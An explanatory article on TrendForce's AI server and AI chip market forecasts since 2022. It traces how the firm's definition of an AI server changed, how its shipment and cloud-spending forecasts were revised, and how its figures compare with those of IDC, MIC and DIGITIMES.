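# TrendForce's forecasts of AI server shipments and AI chip demand since 2022

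## What TrendForce counts as an AI server

TrendForce is a market research firm in Taipei that follows electronics supply chains, from memory chips to solar panels. Since 2023 it has published regular estimates of how many AI servers ship each year. An AI server is a computer, usually in a data centre, with extra processors for training or running AI models. The estimates count machines delivered to buyers in a given period, not machines already in use.

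Kevin Lin founded TrendForce in 2000 as DRAMeXchange, a platform for memory market research. According to its *About Us* page, the firm employs more than 200 people and draws 47% of its clients from the Asia-Pacific region and 28% from North America. The firm also reports that more than 60% of its clients are among the world's 500 largest companies. Memory makers can use a count of AI servers because each one uses far more memory than an ordinary server.

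The public sees mostly press releases, a few paragraphs long, that give a growth rate, some market shares and sometimes a number of units. TrendForce sells the more detailed data. Its *3Q24 AI Server Datasheet* (2024), an Excel file updated every quarter, had a list price of US$40,000. Clients can also buy quarterly analyses, price reports and a fortnightly server bulletin. TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* catalogue lists ten titles on AI servers and memory dated between 23 July and 3 August 2026. A public sample of one paid report, *NVIDIA Plans to Launch GB300 in 2Q25* (2025), has "XXXX" in place of the numbers. The fullest free source is a set of slides by Frank Kung, a senior analyst at the firm, titled *See Generative AI's Impact on the AI Server Market to 2025* (2024). It gives TrendForce's definition of an AI server, the chips the definition covers and the unit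 counts behind the percentages.

### The chips, the buyers and the builders

An ordinary server runs on a central processor, or CPU. An AI server adds AI chips, also called accelerators, to do the heavy arithmetic. Most are GPUs, general-purpose parallel processors such as those Nvidia and AMD sell. Others are ASICs, chips designed for one kind of work, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. Seminara and Fernandez (2025), analysts at the rival research firm IDC, describe an ASIC as a circuit that cannot be reconfigured after manufacture. An FPGA, by contrast, is an array of logic blocks that the user can program.

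The largest buyers are cloud providers such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which run very large data centres. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most of the servers, either directly for the cloud providers or for server brands such as Dell and HPE. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC packages the processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), using a process called CoWoS that most high-end AI chips need.

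Kung defines AI servers as machines for AI training and inference (running a trained model to get answers) with "acceleration chips such as GPU, FPGA, and ASIC". Kung's list of chips ranges from Nvidia's H100, the GPU behind much of the early boom in chatbots, to the L4, an inference card that uses cheaper graphics memory instead of HBM. It also includes AMD's and Intel's FPGAs and chips from Huawei and other Chinese firms. TrendForce's sales page *Navigating the AI Server Market* also includes edge servers, which sit close to the people or devices that use them and carry mid-range GPUs or FPGAs.

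Because TrendForce's definition is broad, its totals include many servers with low-end inference chips. By Kung's figures, these made up about 69% of all AI servers in 2023 and 53% in 2024, so the typical AI server in the 2023 count was a modest inference machine rather than one with H100s. High-end training servers have since gained share. In a June 2026 release carried by EMSNow, a trade news site, TrendForce put them at about 55% of that year's shipments.

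IDC defines accelerated servers in more detail than TrendForce defines AI servers. IDC (2025) classes a server as non-accelerated if its only graphics processor is built into the motherboard, and it has a separate category for servers with discrete FPGAs or ASICs. TrendForce's public definition is a single line, so readers have to use its list of chips to guess how it classifies borderline cases.

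### How TrendForce arrives at a number

In a short public description of its method, TrendForce says it collects first-hand data from server brands, contract manufacturers and leading suppliers, looks at production capacity and manufacturing technology, and combines the results with secondary sources in its own models.

Individual releases and listings show more of what the analysts look at. TrendForce's *Upstream Supply Chain Replenishment and Increased Demand Drive Global Server Shipment Growth* (2024) draws on surveys of contract manufacturers' supply chains and on purchases of CPUs and BMCs, the small controllers operators use to monitor servers remotely. The March 2026 issue of TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) compares growth in motherboard production across contract manufacturers. For AI chips, CoWoS packaging provides a further check, because chips that need it cannot ship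 without it. Kung estimated each supplier's share of the demand on TSMC's packaging lines and put Nvidia's at 48.5% for 2024.

Counting from the supply side helps because cloud providers do not normally publish how many servers they buy, while motherboards and packaged chips pass through a fairly small number of factories, many of them run by Taiwanese companies. But some of what those factories make is parts and half-built machines, which do not count as shipments. In early 2023, for example, TrendForce described piles of unfinished Dell servers in warehouses and at contract manufacturers, in a release which the hardware news site TechPowerUp reposted. An analyst has to judge how much of the factories' output has reached customers, and the public material gives no rule for doing so.

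The releases also do not name the companies surveyed, give a margin of error or separate what was counted from what was modelled, so outsiders can test the figures only by their results. The sample report carries a disclaimer that the accuracy and completeness of its information "are not guaranteed", which is standard legal wording in the trade.

### The change of definition in 2023

TrendForce's earlier count was narrower. *Shipments of AI Servers Will Climb at CAGR of 10.8%*, published on 8 March 2023, estimated that AI servers with general-purpose GPUs made up "almost 1%" of all servers shipped in 2022, but gave no number of units. Two other TrendForce releases from that spring, both reposted by TechPowerUp, imply a 2022 total of about 14.24 million servers. The first forecast 14.43 million for 2023, a rise of 1.31%, and the second lowered the forecast to 13.835 million, a fall of 2.85%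 from 2022. One per cent of the 2022 total is about 142,000, so TrendForce's estimate implies slightly fewer AI servers.

In May the base was six times as large. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecasted to Increase 40% in 2023* defined AI servers as those with GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs and forecast shipments of nearly 1.2 million for the year. Clarke's *AI server shipments to leap up 40% in 2023* gave the figures as 855,000 for 2022 and 1.18 million for 2023. The 2022 figure is 6% of the total of 14.24 million servers.

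2022 was over by then, so a surge in demand cannot explain the difference. The wider scope is the likely cause, though TrendForce did not explain the change or mention the March estimate in its May release.

Adding FPGAs and ASICs does not fully explain the increase, however. In March TrendForce expected GPU server shipments to grow by 8% in 2023, which would have made about 154,000. In May it gave Nvidia's GPUs alone 60–70% of the AI server market, or at least 700,000 servers in the same year. TrendForce must also have started counting many servers with cheaper GPUs. The March release supports this, since the only products it named as mainstream were top-end ones: Nvidia's H100, A100 and A800, and AMD's MI250 series.

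Kung's later figures roughly support this reading. They put high-end Nvidia machines at 18.4% of the 2023 count, or about 217,000 servers. In May 2023, TrendForce had forecast that shipments of servers with A100s and H100s would grow by 50% that year, which implies about 145,000 in 2022, very close to the March figure. This calculation combines a 2023 forecast with shares published in 2024, so some of the agreement may be luck. Still, it suggests that "almost 1%" was a reasonable count of high-end GPU servers and that the 855,000 figure measured something else.

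TrendForce's figures from before May 2023 do not belong in the same series as later ones. The "nearly 9%" share it forecast in May for 2023 is nine times the share it gave in March for 2022, but its growth forecast was 38.4%.

The scope appears not to have changed since then. Kung put 2022 shipments at 877,000, within 3% of the May 2023 base. GPU and ASIC servers made up about 97% of the 2024 count in TrendForce's *Global AI Server Demand Surge Expected to Drive 2024 Market Value* (2024), and TrendForce (2026) forecast 97.5% for 2026. The rest are presumably FPGA servers. The count also still includes servers with lower-end chips, as the contents page of TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis* (2026) has an entry on the shipment share of "Mid-to-Low-Range AI Chips".

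### Servers, chips and dollars

TrendForce counts AI servers, counts the AI chips inside them, and estimates what the servers sell for. These figures are easy to confuse, but the paid data list them separately. TrendForce's *2025年第四季AI伺服器產業數據* (2025), the Chinese listing of the datasheet for the fourth quarter of 2025, has separate sheets for chips, servers and market value.

An edge server can have two modest GPUs, and a data-centre server can have eight H100s. Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack-scale system, a cabinet of 72 linked GPUs sold as one machine.

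| Machine | AI chips | Servers, if a rack counts as one | Servers, if each compute tray counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge server, two modest GPUs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 1 | 18 |

The first two machines each count as one server, although one has four times as many chips and each of those chips is far more powerful. Real servers also differ in chip count. Kung's shares and an estimate of 3.5 million high-end Nvidia GPUs for 2024 imply that high-end Nvidia servers carried about 6.7 GPUs each on average and low-end ones about 2.4.

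TrendForce does not appear to have said publicly whether it counts a rack such as the NVL72 as a single server. The rack contains compute trays, each a computer in its own right. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, each tray has two processor boards, and each board has one CPU and two GPUs. With four GPUs per tray, the rack's 72 GPUs take up 18 trays, so counting each tray as a server would give 18 times as many servers as counting each rack.

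Indirect evidence suggests that TrendForce counts each tray, rather than each rack, as a server. Kung's forecast for 2025 implies roughly 5.6 million high-end Nvidia GPUs in 869,000 servers, or 6.5 per server. He expected HGX machines, which normally hold eight GPUs, to make up 50–60% of the total. The remaining servers would then average between four and five GPUs each, about what a tray holds. If TrendForce had counted many 72-GPU racks as single servers, that average should be much higher.

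In the June 2026 issue of its *Server Market Bulletin* (2026), TrendForce credited demand for AI racks with lifting growth in total server shipments "well above initial estimates". In a market of some 14 million servers, even 100,000 racks would add less than 1% if each rack counted as one server, but about 13%, or 1.8 million servers, if each tray did. The bulletin therefore also suggests that TrendForce counts trays. The evidence is not conclusive, and the firm may have changed its rule over time. TrendForce does track racks separately, and its *2Q26 AI Diamond Datasheet* (2026) lists cloud providers' rack and server shipments on different sheets.

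Servers also differ widely in price. Clarke reported a price of about $10,000 for an A100 and 2 to 2.5 times that for an H100, so the chips alone in an eight-H100 server would have cost $160,000 to $200,000. TrendForce expected 1.67 million AI servers worth $187 billion to ship in 2024, making up 12.2% of all servers shipped and 65% of their value. That works out to an average of about $112,000 for an AI server and a little over $8,000 for any other server.

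Growth rates differ in the same way, depending on whether TrendForce measures servers, chips or value. For 2024, it forecast growth of 41.5% in AI servers, 65% in AI chips and 69% in the value of AI servers. For 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected about 24% more servers and almost 48% more revenue, and attributed the gap mainly to Nvidia's new rack systems.

Even a count of racks or chips can leave out most of a change in spending. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecast that NVL72 rack shipments would rise by more than 50% in 2027 while their value rose by 214%, to over $710 billion. Each of those racks still holds 72 GPUs. Their value rises faster than shipments mainly because TrendForce expects a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, to cost about twice as much as the GB300 rack before it.

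## Shipment forecasts, their revisions and later counts

TrendForce's public forecasts of AI server shipments appear to begin in March 2023. A few months earlier, in a release that TechPowerUp reposted, the firm forecast that growth in total server shipments would slow from 5.1% in 2022 to 3.7% in 2023 as buyers trimmed orders they had placed during the pandemic shortages.

The table lists TrendForce's forecasts and estimates for AI servers since then. The firm did not always publish a unit count or a dollar value, so figures marked ≈ are calculations. Most of the unit counts come from applying TrendForce's later growth rates in sequence to a base of 1.18 million servers in 2023. Where TrendForce wrote "nearly" or "over", the calculation uses the round number.

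| Release | Year forecast | Growth | AI servers | Share of all servers | Dollar value (share of server market) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, old definition | 2023 | 8% | – | – | – |
| April 2023, old definition | 2023 | 15.4% | – | – | – |
| May 2023 | 2023 | 38.4% | 1.18 million | nearly 9% | – |
| May 2023 | 2026 | 29% a year from 2022 | 2.37 million | 15% | – |
| First half of 2024 | 2024 | – | ≈1.65 million | 12.1% | – |
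| July 2024 | 2024 | 41.5% | 1.67 million | 12.2% | over $187bn (65%) |
| January 2025 | 2024 | 46% | ≈1.72 million | – | $205bn (≈67%) |
| January 2025 | 2025 | nearly 28% | ≈2.21 million | over 15% | $298bn (over 70%) |
| February 2025 | 2025 | nearly 28%; low case 20–25%, high case nearly 35% | ≈2.07–2.33 million | – | – |
| July 2025 | 2025 | 24.3% | ≈2.14 million | – | – |
| October 2025 | 2025 | about 24% | ≈2.14 million | – | ≈$303bn |
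| October 2025 | 2026 | over 20% | ≈2.56 million | 17% | ≈$394bn (74%) |
| January to June 2026 | 2026 | about 28% or slightly more | ≈2.73 million | – | – |
| August 2026 | 2026 | nearly 31% | ≈2.80 million | – | – |

### Three forecasts for 2023

In March 2023 TrendForce expected AI server shipments to grow by 8% that year and by 10.8% a year from 2022 to 2026. (The title of the paid report, TrendForce (2023), gives the same annual rate for 2023 to 2027.) Six weeks later *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023* (Liu and Ju, 2023) raised the 2023 forecast to 15.4%, because Microsoft, Meta, Baidu and ByteDance were about to launch generative AI products. At the end of May TrendForce raised it again, to 38.4%.

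The wider definition that TrendForce adopted in May accounts for some of that last jump, but the firm had also become much more optimistic about the high-end GPU servers it was already counting. If its 50% growth forecast for servers with A100s and H100s is the right comparison for Liu and Ju's 15.4%, TrendForce raised its forecast more on a like-for-like basis than the headline figures suggest.

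The March forecast was too low even by its own definition. It projected growth of 10.8% a year from a 2022 base of roughly 142,000 servers, which would have led to about 214,000 in 2026. By Kung's count of high-end Nvidia machines, the market reached that level in 2023.

The May forecast for 2023 proved accurate, though five months of the year had passed when TrendForce made it. In July 2024 TrendForce put 2024 shipments at 1.67 million, up 41.5%, which again implies 1.18 million for 2023. The forecast growth rate looks slightly less accurate than the forecast unit count, because growth from Kung's slightly higher figure for 2022 was about 35%.

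TrendForce's forecast for 2023 was much less accurate for servers overall than for AI servers. In late 2022 it expected total shipments to rise 3.7% in 2023. In the first half of 2024, in another release that TechPowerUp reposted, it forecast total shipments of 13.654 million for 2024, up 2.05%. That implies about 13.4 million in 2023, some 6% fewer than in 2022. AI servers therefore made up 8.8% of the 2023 market, close to the "nearly 9%" TrendForce gave in May 2023, partly because the total was smaller.

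### The correction from 22% to 29%

In the May 2023 release, TrendForce also forecast that AI servers would make up 15% of all servers in 2026. Clarke gave the unit count from the accompanying chart, 2.37 million. Compound annual growth from 2022 to 2026 is 22% in the version of the release that TrendForce issued through Business Wire, but 29% in the version now on its own site.

Only 29% fits the units. Compound growth over four years is the fourth root of the final figure divided by the first, minus one:

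(2.37 million ÷ 0.855 million)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.29

At 22% a year, 855,000 servers would grow to only 1.89 million by 2026. That figure does not fit the 15% market share given in both versions, because it implies a whole market of 12.6 million servers, well below the 13.8 million that TrendForce was forecasting for 2023. A figure of 2.37 million implies a more plausible market of 15.8 million. So 22% was almost certainly a mistake in the text, not an earlier, more cautious forecast. Using the growth rate from the Business Wire copy would understate TrendForce's 2026 forecast by about 480,000 servers.

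### Revisions for 2024, 2025 and 2026

TrendForce raised its estimate of 2024 AI server shipments twice. In the first half of that year, it expected AI servers to make up 12.1% of all server shipments, or about 1.65 million. It raised the figure to 1.67 million in July. By then, TSMC and the memory makers had expanded production, and the wait for an H100 had fallen from 40–50 weeks to less than 16. TrendForce's *AI Server Market Will Keep Growing Through 2025* (2025) then put 2024 shipment growth at 46%, citing demand from server brands and from cloud providers in the US and China for Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100. The estimated value of the servers rose almost 10%, from just over $187 billion to about $205 billion, while the estimated number shipped rose 3%, which implies that the average price rose from about $112,000 to $119,000.

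TrendForce first forecast that AI server shipments would grow by nearly 28% in 2025. EMSNow's *AI Server Growth in 2025 Faces Uncertainties* describes three scenarios that TrendForce then set out in February. One reason for them was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheaply trained models had made investors wonder how many high-end chips AI would need. TrendForce kept 28% as its base case. In the low case, which it thought the next most likely, growth would slow to 20–25% because of tighter US limits on chip exports to China, late deliveries of Nvidia's racks and customers turning away from high-end systems after DeepSeek. The high case of nearly 35% assumed supportive government policy in the US and China, including Stargate, a large American data-centre programme.

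Growth ended up near the top of the low case's range. TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions and US Export Restrictions Slightly Temper AI Server Shipment Growth* (2025) cut the forecast to 24.3% in July. In October, TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) gave about 24% and called this a slight reduction, although nearly all of the reduction from January's figure had come by July. TrendForce blamed restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and minor delays to new products in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It did not mention DeepSeek in either release.

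The cut amounted to about 70,000 servers, but the expected value of the AI server market rose slightly because the high price of Blackwell racks outweighed the lost units. In January TrendForce put the market's 2025 value at $298 billion, which implied growth of 45%. By October it expected growth of almost 48%, which would bring the value to about $303 billion.

The forecast for 2026 has changed the most. In October 2025 TrendForce expected shipments to grow by more than 20%, and TrendForce (2025) repeated this in November. By 20 January 2026 it had raised the figure to more than 28% (*Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*, 2026). TrendForce cited spending by North American cloud providers, government-backed national clouds and the growth of inference, but did not mention its earlier forecast. The two forecasts are consistent, because "more than 20%" sets a minimum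 but no upper limit. Such wording makes the forecasts hard to score.

In spring 2026, TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in total server shipments that year from nearly 20% to about 13% (*Server Growth Slows on Component Delays; 2026 Shipments to Rise 13% YoY*, 2026). Suppliers were giving priority to parts for AI servers, and buyers of ordinary servers were waiting almost a year for CPUs and circuit boards. TrendForce kept its forecast for growth in AI server shipments at about 28%, and the forecast was still "over 28%" in June, according to EMSNow's *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs*.

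TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (3 August 2026) raises the firm's forecast of shipment growth for the year from 28% to nearly 31%, a difference of about 64,000 servers. This appears to be the latest public figure. The firm had seen stronger orders for Nvidia's racks from both the largest cloud providers and smaller data-centre operators. It also expected Google and Amazon to increase production of their own chips in the second half of the year, and Chinese cloud providers to install more domestic chips.

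TrendForce's more recent server forecasts include one from October, which expected shipments of server CPUs to rise by 31% in 2026 and 40% in 2027, as ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026) reported. But the public summaries of its bulletins give no precise figure for AI servers in 2027. TrendForce expected double-digit growth to continue into that year, and two weeks later it called 2027 "poised for record expansion".

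Forecasts that TrendForce made shortly before or during the year they covered have needed fairly small corrections. Its latest estimate of unit shipments is about 4% above the first one for 2024, 3% below it for 2025 and 9% above it for 2026.

### Scoring the May 2023 forecast for 2026

The forecast of 2.37 million servers in 2026 is a harder test, because TrendForce made it more than three years ahead. Chaining the later growth rates gives:

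1.18 million × 1.46 × 1.24 × 1.31 ≈ 2.80 million

That is about 18% more than TrendForce forecast. It expected shipments to double between 2023 and 2026, or grow by about 26% a year. Its later estimates amount to growth of 33% a year.

Nearly all of the shortfall comes from 2024. If the forecast growth is spread evenly across the years, TrendForce expected 26% growth in 2024, but it later estimated 46%. Growth in 2025 and 2026 together is only about 2% more than the even path would have produced, so the forecast's long-run growth rate was roughly right apart from 2024.

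TrendForce's forecast of AI servers' share of 2026 shipments was closer. It had forecast 15% of an implied total of 15.8 million servers, and the share works out to about 17%, or 2.80 million of 16.2 million. The 16.2 million total comes from applying TrendForce's growth estimates of about 5% for 2025 and 13% for 2026 to the 13.654 million servers in 2024. The true share may be lower than 17%, because TrendForce raised its forecast for all servers again in June without giving a public number.

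All of these "actuals" are TrendForce's own later estimates. The firm gave the 46% for 2024 on 6 January 2025, and the 24% for 2025 with two months of the year left. If TrendForce has since revised those years in its paid data, the chain is wrong by the same proportion. A forecaster's later estimates also rely on the same methods and contacts as the original forecast, so this test would not reveal a consistent counting error.

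The 2026 total is also not final. Lee and Li (2026), in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*, reported in November that supply constraints were affecting Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, so growth for the year could be below 31%. The forecast of 2.37 million would probably still be too low. With growth of 28%, the total would be 15% above the forecast, and growth would have to fall below 11% for the forecast to be too high.

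### Counts by MIC and IDC

The Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute (MIC), another Taiwanese research organisation, expects 5.4 million AI servers to ship in 2027, up 17.8% from 2026 (Lee, 2026, *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion*). That implies about 4.6 million in 2026, 64% more than the 2.80 million derived from TrendForce's figures.

MIC and TrendForce have similar figures for total server shipments. MIC forecasts 18.6 million for 2027, up 12.4%, which implies 16.5 million in 2026. TrendForce's figures imply about 16.2 million for 2026. The two must therefore disagree mostly about which servers to call AI servers, which are roughly 28% of the market by MIC's count and 17% by TrendForce's. Different ways of counting racks could not explain this gap on their own, because counting each tray as a server raises the total as well as the AI count.

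A gap of this size is not surprising, because TrendForce's own change of definition in 2023 made its base six times as large. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts 4.65 million AI servers for 2027, which is below MIC's figure but 66% above TrendForce's 2026 level. Joining the different firms' series would give misleading growth rates.

The definition of an AI server affects reported growth rates as well as shipment levels. Combined with the July 2024 total, Kung's shares imply that shipments of low-end inference servers grew by about 9% in 2024, while those of high-end servers more than doubled. TrendForce's 41.5% is a weighted average of the two growth rates. A firm that excluded low-end servers would have reported growth of over 100% for the same year.

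Servers with GPUs or other accelerators made up just under 70% of worldwide server revenue in the first half of 2026, based on IDC's quarterly tracker. TrendForce had forecast 74% for the whole year. *AI boom lifts worldwide server revenue to $122.6bn* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) gives IDC's first-quarter figures as $68.9 billion for GPU servers and $17.7 billion for servers with other accelerators, together 71% of the market. For the second quarter, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives $87.4 billion and $27.5 billion, or 69%.

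The four-point difference is small given how the definitions vary. IDC counts a server as non-accelerated if the customer adds the accelerator later, while TrendForce's public definition has no such rule. Higher prices for non-accelerated servers also reduce AI servers' share of the total. Stolarski and colleagues found that the average non-accelerated server cost 33.5% more than a year earlier, mainly because of memory prices and scarce components. TrendForce made its forecast in October 2025, before most of that increase.

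The shares are similar, but the estimates of the market's size differ widely. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) puts server revenue at $453.5 billion in 2025, up 78.2%, which implies about $255 billion in 2024. TrendForce's estimate for 2024 was higher, at $306 billion. For 2026, IDC's estimate is the higher one. It now forecasts $685 billion in its text and $702 billion in its table, while TrendForce's October 2025 figures imply at least $530 billion. TrendForce's dollar forecast for 2026 is probably out of date, because the firm has since forecast over $710 billion for Nvidia's NVL72 racks alone in 2027, more than it had expected the entire server market to be worth in 2026.

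IDC's unit counts are harder to reconcile with TrendForce's. IDC expects total server shipments to rise by about 12% in 2026, close to the 13% TrendForce forecast in April. But Stolarski and colleagues reported that shipments of GPU servers fell by 10.8% in the second quarter from a year earlier, while their average price rose from about $118,600 to $170,200. Servers with ASICs and FPGAs may have offset the fall, since revenue from them more than tripled. But total server shipments grew by 15.4% and non-accelerated ones by 16.7%, so shipments of accelerated servers must have grown by less than 15.4%. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow at about twice that rate for the full year.

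IDC and TrendForce roughly agree on how many GPU servers are shipping in 2026 but not on whether the number is rising. Dividing IDC's GPU server revenue by the average price gives about 514,000 machines in the quarter. TrendForce forecast 2.80 million AI servers for the year and expected about 70% of them to carry GPUs, which averages 490,000 a quarter.

Timing may explain part of this, because TrendForce expected several new systems to ramp up in the second half of the year. How each firm counts racks could matter more. A customer who buys one 72-GPU rack instead of nine eight-GPU servers gets the same number of GPUs. If IDC counts the rack as one server, its count falls from nine to one. If TrendForce counts each of the rack's 18 trays as a server, as the evidence suggests it does, its count rises from nine to 18.

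## Shares of chip suppliers and forecasts of cloud spending

Since 2023 TrendForce has put Nvidia's share of the market at about 80%, 60–70%, 64% and 70%. It measured these shares against different totals, so they do not show that Nvidia's share fell and then recovered.

### Nvidia, AMD and ASICs

| Release | Year covered | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2023 | Nvidia about 80%, AMD about 20% | GPUs in servers |
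| May 2023 | 2023 | Nvidia 60–70%, cloud providers' own ASICs over 20% | AI servers |
| July 2024 | 2024 | GPU servers about 71%, ASIC servers 26% | AI servers |
| July 2024 | 2024 | Nvidia nearly 90%, AMD about 8% | AI servers with GPUs |
| July 2024 | 2024 | Nvidia about 64% | AI servers (see below) |
| October 2025 | 2025 | Nvidia about 70% | "AI chip market", unit not given |
| January 2026 | 2026 | GPU servers 69.7%, ASIC servers 27.8% | AI servers |
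| April 2026 | 2026 | GPU servers over 70% | AI servers |

The 64% that TrendForce gave in July 2024 follows from two other figures in the same release. GPU servers made up about 71% of AI servers, and Nvidia had close to 90% of those:

0.71 × 0.90 ≈ 0.64

TrendForce described the 64% as Nvidia's share of all AI chips used in AI servers, but the calculation suggests it is a share of servers. A share of chips would also depend on how many chips each kind of server holds.

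AMD's apparent fall from 20%, TrendForce's figure in March 2023, to 8% is probably due largely to the wider definition adopted that May. Counting servers with cheap inference cards, such as Nvidia's L4, would lower AMD's share even if AMD sold as many GPUs as before.

TrendForce's 70% figure for Nvidia in 2025 is probably a share of chips rather than servers. GPU servers of all brands made up only about 70% of the market in 2024 and 2026, so a 70% server share for Nvidia would leave almost nothing for AMD. The rise from 64% to 70% is therefore not evidence that Nvidia gained market share.

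In the same October 2025 release, TrendForce expected ASIC shipments to "surpass those of GPUs" in 2026. In January 2026, it forecast that ASIC servers would make up 27.8% of 2026 AI server shipments and GPU servers 69.7%. Both forecasts could hold only if the average ASIC server had more than 2.5 times as many chips as the average GPU server. In October, TrendForce probably meant that ASIC shipments would grow faster than GPU shipments, as it forecast in January.

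TrendForce called 27.8% the highest ASIC share since 2023, but it is less than two percentage points above the 2024 figure. Applying these shares to TrendForce's latest totals gives about 450,000 ASIC servers in 2024 and 780,000 in 2026, an increase of about 74%, compared with about 60% for GPU servers. In April TrendForce slightly lowered its forecast of the ASIC share because delays to Meta's own chips had increased demand for GPUs.

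The ASIC share depends heavily on Google. DRAMeXchange's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026), a release on TrendForce's memory-market site, forecasts that nearly 78% of the AI servers shipped to Google in 2026 will contain TPUs. Google is the only large cloud provider for which TrendForce expects ASIC servers to outnumber GPU servers. It expects GPUs to make up nearly 60% of Amazon's AI servers and over 80% of Meta's. That may change as other companies' chips reach volume production. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* forecasts larger volumes from Meta and Microsoft in 2027.

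### The DIGITIMES forecast for 2027

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research firm, forecast a much larger shift on 30 November 2026. It expects 4.65 million AI servers to ship in 2027, with Google's TPU servers making up more than 40% of them and overtaking Nvidia's. That is at least 1.86 million TPU servers, or about 2.4 times as many as all the ASIC servers in TrendForce's figures for 2026.

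A year's growth explains some of the gap. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), published in October, forecasts that shipments of TPU chips will rise by 134% in 2027, to 8.0 million. If the number of TPUs per server stays the same, 1.86 million TPU servers in 2027 would mean about 795,000 in 2026. That is still slightly more than TrendForce's total for every company's ASIC servers, including those of Amazon, Meta and the Chinese cloud providers.

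DIGITIMES ranks the suppliers differently by chips than by servers. In its chip forecast, Nvidia stays ahead in 2027 with 9.1 million chips, or 35.1% of the market, against 30.9% for Google. In its server forecast, Google leads. Both can be true if a TPU server holds fewer chips than an Nvidia server. Dividing 8.0 million TPUs by 1.86 million servers gives about 4.3 per server, while Nvidia's chips would average at least 4.9 per server if it has fewer servers than Google.

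Low-end servers could explain most of the difference between TrendForce's and DIGITIMES's figures for ASICs' market share. DIGITIMES's forecast covers only high-end chips, and its growth rates imply shipments of about 15.8 million chips in 2026, 46% of them ASICs. High-end training servers make up about 55% of TrendForce's server count for that year. If all the ASIC servers are high-end training servers, ASICs have about half of TrendForce's high-end market, close to DIGITIMES's 46%. Some ASIC servers are probably used for inference, so ASICs' actual share of that market may be lower.

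Low-end servers do not explain the difference in volume, because excluding them widens it. TrendForce's high-end group would contain about 1.5 million servers in 2026, which would need about ten chips each to account for DIGITIMES's 15.8 million. An NVL72 tray has four chips, and an HGX machine normally has eight. Either DIGITIMES expects more chips than TrendForce does, or TrendForce counts some ASIC systems in units larger than a tray. The public material does not show which, but a real disagreement about ASIC volumes seems likely.

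DIGITIMES had also forecast faster growth than TrendForce for 2026. *Google TPU stays strong, Inventec confident for 2026 server outlook*, by Lee and Kuo, reports that its analysts expected shipments to rise by 64.2% for ASIC servers and 43.8% for GPU servers. Combined growth would therefore be at least 43.8%, compared with TrendForce's forecast of nearly 31% for all AI servers. If DIGITIMES leaves out low-end machines, which have grown slowly, that would again explain part of the gap. DIGITIMES's forecast of 3.325 million TPUs for 2026 has barely changed since, as the October report implies about 3.4 million. The surge in TPUs that would put Google ahead is therefore forecast almost entirely for 2027.

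IDC's revenue data are some evidence of a rapid rise in ASICs. The growth rates that Stolarski and colleagues reported imply that servers with ASICs or FPGAs brought in about 24% of accelerated server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. Higher prices could account for some of the increase.

TrendForce also expects TPU shipments to grow rapidly in 2027 and Meta to deploy many more of its own chips. But it has not published a split between GPUs and ASICs for that year, so its forecast cannot yet be compared directly with DIGITIMES's.

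### Revisions to the 2026 spending forecast

TrendForce also forecasts the largest cloud providers' capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers. The forecasts originally covered eight companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the US, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. TrendForce added a ninth, TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, in May 2026. The last column of the table shows the 2025 spending implied by each total and its growth rate.

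| Release | Companies | 2026 total | Growth in 2026 | Implied 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | eight | over $520bn | 24% | $419bn |
| 6 November 2025 | eight | over $600bn | 40% | $429bn |
| 20 January 2026 | five North American | – | 40% | – |
| 25 February 2026 | eight | over $710bn | about 61% | $441bn |
| 6 May 2026 | nine | about $830bn | 79% | $464bn |
| 3 August 2026 | nine | over $886.7bn | about 90% | $467bn |
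| 25 August 2026 | "major" cloud providers | – | 98% | – |
| 14 October 2026 | nine | over $957bn | 106% | $465bn |

TrendForce raised the total by $80 billion less than four weeks after publishing its first forecast, *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025). The 40% growth rate it gave in January 2026 looks the same as before but covers only the five North American companies, so it doesn't show whether TrendForce had changed its view of the Chinese ones.

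The rise in TrendForce's 2026 forecast from $710 billion in February to $830 billion in May is the only increase that combines a revision with a change in the list of companies. Adding ByteDance raised the implied 2025 total by about $23 billion. At TrendForce's earlier growth rate of 61%, the longer list would have raised the 2026 forecast to about $747 billion. Adding ByteDance therefore accounts for roughly $37 billion of the $120 billion increase, and the revision accounts for the other $83 billion. These figures are approximate because TrendForce rounds its growth rates and often gives totals as "over" some amount.

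TrendForce has not changed its list of companies again, so all the later increases reflect higher spending forecasts for the same companies. Growth of 106% would bring the original eight companies' 2026 spending to about $908 billion, about 75% more than TrendForce forecast a year earlier. That difference is far larger than the error in any AI server shipment forecast that TrendForce made shortly before the year it covered.

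### TrendForce's forecasts and company guidance

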